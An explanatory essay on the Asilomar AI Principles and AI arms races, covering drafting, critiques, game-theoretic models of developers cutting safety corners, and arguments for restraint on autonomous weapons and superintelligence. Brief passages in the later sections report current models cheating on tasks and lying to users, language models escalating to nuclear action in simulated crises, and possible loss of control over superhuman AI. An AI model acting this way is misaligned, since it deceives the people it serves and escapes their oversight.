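# Ethical Principles Against an AI Arms Race: Early Restraint on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Superintelligence

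## What the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles say about racing

An AI arms race is a competition in which each side builds a dangerous AI capability mainly because it expects the others to build it. Since 2015, many AI researchers have called for restraint on two such capabilities before competition makes restraint too difficult. One is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without further human decision once someone has activated them. This includes a drone sent out to find and kill anyone who fits a description, but not one that fires when its remote pilot presses a button. The other is superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

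Early restraint means limiting a capability before it is sold, widely built or relied on. Governments can impose it through laws and treaties. Researchers can also try to impose it on themselves through a community norm, a rule that members of a profession expect each other to follow and enforce through approval, refusal and exclusion rather than law. For example, a community norm is at work when a robotics professor turns down a weapons contract and her colleagues think better of her for it.

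The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 guidelines, are among the earliest attempts to write down ethical norms for AI. Six of them bear directly on racing. The view that lethal autonomous weapons and superintelligence both need early restraint draws on all six, though it appears in none of them.

### The meeting, the drafting and the signatures

Technology entrepreneurs and academics founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. From 5 to 8 January 2017, it gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to follow up a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The centre was already known for a 1975 meeting where molecular biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA.

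*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) names more than 150 participants, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Elon Musk, and the academic researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, though Amodei now runs its rival Anthropic. Human Rights Watch and the American Civil Liberties Union each had a speaker on the policy panels. Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among the sponsors. Many of the people best placed to start a race for superintelligence therefore attended and could object to any wording against one.

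Before the conference, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and looked for overlaps. They then surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and further principles, and brought a heavily revised list to California. Small groups discussed the list there and sometimes returned several competing versions of one principle. In a final survey, the organisers measured support for every version and kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

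Little more than a tenth of the participants could block a principle, so wording that told anyone to stop work probably had little chance of being adopted. In Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander, who took part, described most of the proposals as "generic platitudes". Even so, friends at other tables told him of everything from eye-rolling to arguments that nearly came to blows.

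The list was public and gathering signatures by 31 January 2017, the date of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*. By April 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 5,720 signatures. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* divides them into 1,797 researchers in AI and robotics and 3,923 others, so fewer than a third of the signers belong to the profession whose norms the list was supposed to express. A California resolution, available on LegiScan, also reproduces all 23 principles.

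### Six principles that bear on racing

The drafters sorted the list under three headings and scattered the matter of racing across all of them.

| Principle | Heading | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 4, Research Culture | Research issues | "cooperation, trust, and transparency" among those who research and develop AI |
| 5, Race Avoidance | Research issues | "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" |
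| 18, AI Arms Race | Ethics and values | "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided" |
| 19, Capability Caution | Longer-term issues | In the absence of consensus, no "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities" |
| 22, Recursive Self-Improvement | Longer-term issues | "strict safety and control measures" for AI designed to improve or copy itself, where its quality or quantity could rise rapidly |
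| 23, Common Good | Longer-term issues | Superintelligence only "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity rather than one state or organisation |

The Race Avoidance principle presupposes that companies and laboratories will keep building AI, and calls on them to cooperate on safety standards. A group of companies could follow it fully and still race, as long as each ran the agreed tests first. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) collected reactions to the principle. Susan Craw, a professor of AI, doubted that anyone could police it "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle", which would make it a community norm. The philosopher Patrick Lin thought AI researchers came from so many fields that they lacked cohesion, and he saw little basis for cooperation without a shared culture. On his account, the principle on research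 culture lays the groundwork for the one on racing.

That culture worked by approval and exclusion, so it had little influence on people outside the group. Slate Star Codex records a worry at the conference that two teams equally close to superintelligence would probably both skip safety testing if arriving first brought a large advantage. Regulation might prevent this within one country, but preventing it between countries would require cooperation. The attendees were mostly Americans and Europeans, and they realised that they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers.

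The principle titled "AI Arms Race" covers only lethal autonomous weapons. A footnote in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) confirms this and leaves racing between companies to the Race Avoidance principle. The principle opposes a race in these weapons rather than the weapons themselves, so it would arguably not apply to a state that acquired them while no rival followed. It is also worded so that no one in particular has to avoid the race. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Conn that the principle "doesn't seem to have any operational form". He expected each side in a race to blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Bart Selman of Cornell, who sat on the conference's organising committee, agreed that countries should avoid such a race but called whether they can "a much harder question". He thought the principle was valuable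 for getting countries to discuss the trade-offs, as they had over atomic and biological weapons.

Capability Caution restricts what people assume about AI, but not what they build. It matters because anyone who is sure that AI will level off below human ability has no reason to plan for superintelligence. Weld accepted the principle as a scientist but disliked that it seemed to him to imply superhuman AI was close. He feared this would distract from job losses and terrorists' use of AI. The Future of Life Institute reports his view alongside the opposite opinion of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy compared the principle to the habit in cryptography of preparing for the worst case, since the preparation does no harm if the assumption proves wrong. This reasoning holds for safety research but less well for restraint, which has drawbacks if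 the danger never comes.

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that builds its more capable successors. The principle on it is the only one of the six that uses "must" instead of "should", but it does not list any measures or name an inspector. The Common Good principle sets a condition on the purpose and benefits of superintelligence. A developer that believed its motives were good could sincerely claim to meet that condition on the day it started work.

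### From six sentences to one rule

The word "avoided" in the text fairly directly implies early restraint on weapons, because countries can end a race that has begun but can avoid one only by acting beforehand.

The argument for restraint on superintelligence takes more steps. Capability Caution leaves open the possibility that superintelligence can be built. Two neighbouring principles, on the importance of advanced AI and on its risks, call for planning in proportion to its expected impact, including "catastrophic or existential risks". Race Avoidance is based on the idea that competitors will cut corners. Together with the conditions on self-improving systems and on superintelligence, these principles imply that developers should have strict controls ready before they build either. To conclude that developers should wait, a reader must also assume that nobody yet has adequate controls,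 or that nobody can devise them while racing. Many of the signers may well have believed this, but the principles do not state it, and they include no moratorium, no threshold at which work would stop and no way of checking who complies.

Later documents from the same organisers are blunter. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons hold that people must never let a machine decide to kill someone, whether or not anyone is racing. The institute's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, cites the Asilomar list and demands a public and verifiable pause in training the most powerful systems, with a government moratorium if companies will not agree quickly. Its *Our position on AI* (2024) opposes even developing AI that poses extreme risks, including loss of control over superhuman systems. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which the institute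 also hosts, calls for an outright prohibition until certain conditions are met. The 2017 principles do not call for a ban on superintelligence, and citing them in support of one attributes these later positions to them.

### Hibbard's wider arms race

In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) explained on 1 February why he would not sign the principles. Bill Hibbard writes on AI safety and ethics. The organisers had invited him to Puerto Rico but not to Asilomar. He had signed a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons and welcomed the principle on them, but he objected that armies are only one kind of competitor.

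Companies and political parties also use AI to compete, and he expected both contests to produce results that most people would reject if they could foresee them. In the economic race, the owners of large AI systems might grow enormously rich while people who lost their jobs lived on subsistence payments. The principles on sharing benefits and prosperity do not clearly rule this out. Once technology could enhance human brains, unequal wealth would turn into unequal intelligence, and humanity might in effect split into several species. For the political race, he pointed to the use of data in the American presidential campaigns of 2008, 2012 and 2016, and to free internet services that earn money by carrying paid persuasion. If talking machines smarter than people become constant companions, and children learn to speak from them, the same business model could push whole communities into holding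 the same opinions.

Hibbard is more accurate than the Asilomar drafters about how broad the problem is. An arms race can involve technologies other than weapons. Companies that build superintelligence mainly because they fear their rivals will are in one too, but the Race Avoidance principle covers only their safety standards.

Hibbard's remedy was transparency about the purpose and means of every advanced AI system, which developers should disclose to everyone. The Asilomar list has transparency principles only for the causes of harm and for judicial decisions. Hibbard argued that without broader transparency, the public must trust "technology elites" to resolve the ambiguities in the other principles reasonably. He answered the objection that openness would help malicious builders by arguing that competitors are limited more by data than by algorithms. He added that governments could find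 secret projects, because such projects use large amounts of computing power, bandwidth and electricity, and their systems cannot learn without contact with the outside world. He thought the stakes for humanity outweighed any lost competitive advantage.

If only one developer publishes its work, it gives that work to rivals that don't publish theirs, so transparency needs the same mutual assurance as slowing down. Detection would help only partly. A large electricity bill, for example, shows that somebody is running a large system but reveals little about what the system is for.

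### Vagueness, enforcement and the organisers' reply

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that many of the principles are too vague and inconsistent to hold anyone to. They ask what would count as a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policy-makers, and how benefits would reach everybody in an unequal world. They also object that the organisers chose the participants, that the wider public had no part in setting the agenda, and that many of those involved had a financial stake in AI. The list of sponsors lends some support to the last objection, though an industry norm written without the industry's involvement would also have problems.

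Enforcement is the more serious gap. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had produced statements of AI ethics, and noted that their principles closely resemble those of medical ethics. Doctors, however, have common aims and duties to their patients, a long professional history, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional bodies that hold them to account. AI developers have none of these. This weakens a community norm against racing, because the threat of exclusion deters only people who need to belong to the community.

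Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, compared 21 sets of guidelines, including the Asilomar list, and found that violating them carried no penalty stronger than damage to reputation or the loss of a professional membership. He judged the goals on the military AI arms race "massively underachieved", but offered no measurements to support this. He also carelessly writes that none of the guidelines discusses existential threats, though the Asilomar principle on risks explicitly names them.

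An experiment that Hagendorff cites is stronger evidence. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to make eleven ethical decisions, on matters such as user data and honesty towards customers. Those who had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computing, showed no statistically significant difference from the others on any decision. This is evidence against the hope that reading a principle changes conduct. The study did not test whether colleagues who refuse and disapprove can change it.

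The organisers treated the list as a starting point and discussed the principles one at a time in a series of articles. Conn closed the article on arms races with a remark by Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia who had led the 2015 weapons letter: "Of course, it's just a start. … a work in progress." She added that the principles were the beginning of a conversation and that broad discussion of each one had to follow. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness, given how many people had to agree in a few days, but it does not answer Weld's question about what force a principle has when each side says the other is racing.

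The organisers later came to agree with their critics about enforcement. For the British government's AI summit of November 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *UK AI Safety Summit* recommended "hard law" that would require companies to prove their experiments safe before developing advanced systems. The institute argued that experience had shown companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. It now describes the leading developers as locked in a race that "is already forcing them to cut corners", which the Race Avoidance principle had called on them to prevent together.

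## Why competing developers cut back on caution

The corner-cutting that the Race Avoidance principle is meant to prevent can happen even when every competitor would prefer to be careful.

### A worked example

In an example with illustrative numbers, two teams compete to build a powerful AI system. The winner gets a prize worth 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each team can work carefully or hurry. If a team that hurried wins, its system has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which leaves both teams with nothing.

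If both teams are careful, each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 50. If both hurry, the chances are still even, but the prize survives only 70% of the time, so each expects 35. If only one team hurries, it wins 90% of the time and expects 63, while the careful team expects 10.

| What the team expects | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Team is careful | 50 | 10 |
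| Team hurries | 63 | 35 |

Each team expects more from hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and expect 35 each, when they could have expected 50 each if both worked carefully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither team is greedy or careless. Without a rival, a team would expect 100 from working carefully and 70 from hurrying, so it would take its time.

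Suppose hurrying carries a penalty k, perhaps legal or reputational. If k is above 13, hurrying against a careful rival brings less than 50, so a team does best to be careful if its rival is. If k is above 25, hurrying brings less than 10 even against a rival that hurries, so being careful is best whatever the rival does. Between 13 and 25, the teams are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to be careful if, and only if, it expects the other to be.

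In an assurance game, the outcome depends on how much the teams trust each other. With a penalty of 16, a team should be careful only if it is at least 75% sure that its rival will be. That threshold falls to 25% with a penalty of 22. Verification, which means checking that others keep to an agreed limit, can give teams the confidence they lack. It doesn't help when the penalty is below 13, because a team then gains most by hurrying even if it knows its rival is careful.

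Fear of the disaster can partly replace the penalty. With no penalty, a developer whose rival is careful does best to be careful too once the chance of disaster passes 44%, but one whose rival is hasty does best to be careful only above 80%.

### Capability, enmity and information

In the best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), n teams each decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

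Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher the maximum skill level, µ, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is decisive if µ is close to 0 but hardly matters if µ is 10.

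The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

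s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, and less careful when there is more enmity or there are more rivals.

Two other cases give the teams more information. If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x / (en − e + 1), so weak teams take the most risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a close rival takes large risks. For µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

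| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

In the model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. Two hostile teams in that position take full precautions, but if they can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 42%, because they are sometimes closely matched. When enmity is low and skill matters little, this public information is safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also lower the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

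Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case of ignorance, because groups knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of companies that can test each other's products. They suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams as remedies.

Their finding is limited evidence against Hibbard's call for transparency, because the teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements or respond to what a rival does. They can use information only to work out how close the race is. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

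### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, looked for ways to keep competing developers from cutting back on caution. They asked why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer was that regulators, courts and customers penalize drug companies for unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and the worst accidents could cost more than any company could pay.

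On their account, a company should cooperate, meaning that it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is its confidence that the rival will cooperate, and the other letters are the four possible payoffs. Each of their five conditions for cooperation changes one of these terms.

| Condition | What changes | In the worked example |
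|---|---|---|
| High trust | Confidence that the rival will be careful (p) | Not fixed |
| Shared upside | A higher payoff when both are careful (a) | 50 |
| Low exposure | A smaller loss from being careful alone (b) | 10 |
| Low advantage | A smaller gain from hurrying alone (c) | 63 |
| Shared downside | A lower payoff when both hurry (d) | 35 |

Trust alone does not help in the worked example, because 63 is more than 50 even if p is 100%. Somebody first has to raise the 50 or lower the 63, for example by rewarding careful developers or fining hasty ones. Trust can then build on itself, because a company that shows it trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back. Distrust spreads in the same way. Askell and colleagues therefore wanted companies to be open about their intentions and conduct, and to let outsiders oversee more of their work. Under their proposal, companies could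 still compete on everything except safety.

The researchers acknowledged limits to their analysis. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, yet in many industries later entrants do better because they learn from the pioneer's mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward and punish each other, so modeling their competition as a one-time game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. On the other hand, defection, which means doing work that others are holding back from, is much harder to spot in a real company than in a table of payoffs. An agreement to "develop responsibly" is so vague that a company might break it without noticing.

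The evidence since then is thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure, in which a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on whether these work long term.

### What the models of 2025 and 2026 change

In newer models, competitors can observe and respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any moment. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, deliberately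 slowing the growth of their AI capabilities to match the threshold's rate.

The results fall into three ranges of risk, much like those for the penalty k. When the risk is low, the firms race and cannot sustain pacing. When it is high, pacing is stable and racing at all times is unstable. In the middle range, both are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of a firm's top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If safety moves at half of top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races at once. Both firms would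 prefer to slow down together, but neither can make that happen alone.

Faster safety research favours pacing in this model, because racing then closes less of the gap to the threshold. The model's result about information also differs from the 2013 finding. If firms can hide new systems for some time before release, a firm that breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if the delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten this delay.

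The two findings are compatible. Knowing a rival's strength is dangerous if a team can only use that knowledge to decide how many risks to take, but knowing how a rival behaves is useful when restraint depends on the threat of a response.

One limit of the model is its assumption that safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, which leaves out the possibility that racing firms deprive that research of money or staff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the same simplification among the limits of its own model, along with the assumption of two identical players.

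*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how rivalry affects the pace of three frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. In the model, progress from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months when the developers race and 69 months when they follow a common rule that serves their joint interest.

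Gan attributes the difference in risk between racing and the common rule to two causes, the contest for the prize and each company bearing only part of the danger it creates. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap. The contest's share depends on which cause is removed first, and it averages 65% over the two orders.

The 18 months and the 75% describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model also assumes how much computing power racing companies use for research, then makes the contest just strong enough to produce that amount, so the contest looks important partly because the model was set up that way.

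One of Gan's comparisons is directly relevant to the Asilomar wording. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while the common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%. If these figures are even roughly right, shared safety standards would leave most of the danger in place unless companies also slowed down.

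The newer models mostly confirm that more competitors mean more danger. In Gan's model, each company races harder when it has more competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Their model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or exceed humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks.

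States may have different incentives. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two rival powers that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. They allow a catastrophe to be far worse than losing to the other side, and this produces four possible situations:

- **Preemption**: both race. This is most likely when the two are almost level.
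- **Trust**: both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone. This is an assurance game.
- **Subversion**: the leader pauses, and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake.
- **Safe harmony**: both pause out of self-interest, because the possible catastrophe outweighs anything they could win.

A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage and, within limits, when it is uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Roussel and colleagues admit that a moratorium currently seems to have limited room, though they think that room is growing as people take the risk more seriously. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Their "pause" is milder than the word suggests, because a leader that pauses can still win.

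Subversion is the most troubling of the four, because a leader's caution gives less careful developers an opportunity. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the same worry about developers who are willing to abandon safety altogether. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also predicts that racing will encourage secrecy, which would lengthen the delay that makes pacing hard to sustain.

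All these models assume that competitors calculate. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do by analysing the choices of 338 participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

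The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would matter, but the results supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their rival had done so. This was the most robust result, and it is what one would expect in an assurance game.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. Players who were ahead tended to play more safely, but the effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The effect appears to reverse among players whose own last choice was unsafe. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risks, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

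### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, rejects the term "AI arms race". In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon. He says countries are competing to adopt it, but their competition doesn't meet the traditional definition of an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he estimated that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget and called the rivalry with China an "adoption competition".

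Scharre is right about AI in general, but his point does not apply to lethal autonomous weapons, because they are weapons. Restraint also depends on whether each side builds mainly because it expects the others to, and the share of a budget reveals little about that motive. Scharre does think the competition can do harm, since armed forces that believe they are in a race may skimp on testing and field systems that fail in dangerous ways. He also told TIME that a lack of coordination could still lead to a dangerous arms race.

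Much of the competition between AI companies is ordinary commercial rivalry. They build AI because customers pay for it, and they would presumably sell chatbots and coding tools even without rivals. Such rivalry can benefit everyone else even when companies are trapped in it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts sellers but helps buyers. In a race that lowers safety, however, outsiders share the losses. The term "arms race" fits only the haste that a company would give up if its rivals slowed down too.

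Talk of a race can do harm by itself. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) treat the race narrative as a source of risk alongside any actual race. They consider dangers including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. The worked example shows one way such talk could lead to corner-cutting. With a penalty of 19, a team should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to be careful. If speeches about a race lower its estimate from 60% to 40%, it should hurry, even though nothing about the rival has changed. If the rival sees this, it has good reason to hurry too. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also warned that the arms race narrative gets the risks of AI wrong and adds new ones.

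In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that people may be racing even though it is not in their interest. She compares three games between two players who each own ten units and can spend one unit on building. In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the suicide race, if either player builds, everything is destroyed. In the safety-or-suicide race, if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed.

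| Expected result for one player | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

Building is always a player's best choice in an arms race and never in a suicide race. In an assurance game, which falls between the two, each player should do whatever the other does. With Grace's payoffs, the arms race becomes an assurance game when the chance of destruction passes 45%, and a suicide race when it passes 90%. Grace stresses that she made these numbers up, and she argues that nobody should assume AI is an arms race without checking the payoffs.

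Those thresholds are high compared with what most experts believe. Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that nearly half of more than 550 AI researchers she had surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. At 10%, her game is still an arms race if a player loses only the ten units from destruction. It becomes an assurance game if that loss is more than 80 units, eight times what a player can lose to a rival. Many people would consider human extinction a much greater loss than that.

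However, in this game a second builder adds no danger if the rival is going to build anyway, so valuing survival more highly does not make it wise to hold back alone. In reality a second builder may well add to the danger, for example by pushing the first to hurry, and Grace lists this among the things a simple model leaves out.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) takes the opposing view that a company is better off moving fast whatever its rivals do. It argues that a company that moves fast gains a decisive lead if its competitors hold back, and that one that slows down risks elimination if they do not. It cites OpenAI as an example of this pressure, since the company began as a non-profit and changed its structure twice to raise more money. This reasoning works for market share, but it considers only a company's position relative to others and leaves out a disaster that would harm all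 of them.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the same reasoning as applied to states, arguing that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom, which is a fair way to show how much depends on that estimate.

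A race can continue even when nobody gains from winning. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing although achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company may build a system it considers worse than no system at all if it thinks a rival's would be worse still.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares competing AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In her view, other cities pulling in horses is no reason to want the biggest one.

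She also asks whose payoffs the table shows. An investor or researcher who wants money or fame may gain a great deal if one company beats another, while most people would hardly notice the difference. The competition may therefore be a real race for the investor but only a risk for everyone else.

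## The argument for restraint before a capability exists

Competitors who would all rather be careful can still end up hurrying, but this alone does not show that they should stop before anyone has built the dangerous capability. Supporters of early restraint need a longer argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
2. Once some have the capability, others will feel forced to follow.
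3. Restraint costs less before money, armies and careers depend on the capability.
4. People can define the capability in advance.
5. Enough of those able to build it would comply.
6. The benefits forgone are smaller than the harm avoided.

If all six premises are true, anyone who could build the capability should hold back now.

Public debate tends to concentrate on the harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) analyses the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book's central claim is that building superintelligence causes catastrophe. Concluding that countries should shut down frontier AI development now and by treaty also requires the premises about cost, definition, compliance and benefits.

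The argument's premises are also in tension, because the more strongly competitors feel forced to follow each other, the less likely they are to comply with a limit. Both premises can be true if the competitors are in an assurance game, where each prefers restraint as long as it expects the others to show restraint too.

### Grave and irreversible harm

One view is that autonomous weapons need no special rule because their harm resembles that of other weapons. An autonomous weapon kills a limited number of people at a time, and an army can withdraw a model that malfunctions. The US Department of Defense's directive on these weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires them to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or get further input from the operator.

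Supporters of a ban reply that the harm comes from removing the human decision, even when the weapon works. International humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, and ThePrint reports that some governments see a gap in accountability when a machine selects the target. Machines might also escalate a conflict. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally took violent or nuclear action. However, these were chatbots in a simulation, so the experiment is weak evidence about drones. The harm from autonomous weapons is grave, but their spread is harder to reverse than any single use.

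The harm from superintelligence would be total and permanent if it came, but nobody has seen it happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this harm is likely. The institute wants AI development halted. A model's behaviour emerges from automated training rather than from code that engineers write line by line, and nobody can read its goals or set them by hand. Current models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. If developers cannot fix these problems, they may not be able to control a system that outthinks them, and people might not survive a first failure to learn from it.

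A sceptic could object that all this is extrapolation. Roussel and colleagues cite data from over 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as human extinction, but these are guesses rather than measurements. Scher and colleagues respond that a precise number is unnecessary, because governments already impose strict rules on risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. This argument is persuasive if the researchers' estimates are even roughly informed, but less so if they come from imagination alone, since people can imagine many ways for the world to end. The misbehaviour of existing models is some evidence that the estimates are based on more than imagination.

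### The pressure to follow

Armies may want autonomy whether or not their enemies have it. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe "last mile" autonomy, in which a drone completes the final part of an attack by itself. Ukrainian firms developed it because Russian jamming cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. An article in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical for the United States as it prepares to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications.

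If jamming creates the demand for autonomous weapons, an agreement that relied only on mutual promises not to build them would leave one of the main motives in place. The premise still holds for weapons, because an army whose drones fail under jamming will feel pressure to match one whose drones do not. Speed adds to this pressure, and Wood and colleagues expect that as combat gets faster, commanders may start to see the human in the system as a bottleneck.

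People may race to build superintelligence despite the obvious objection that nobody has to join what Grace calls a suicide race. They disagree about whether it is one, and some join even when they see the danger. Scher and colleagues point to Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he takes part because others would build it without him.

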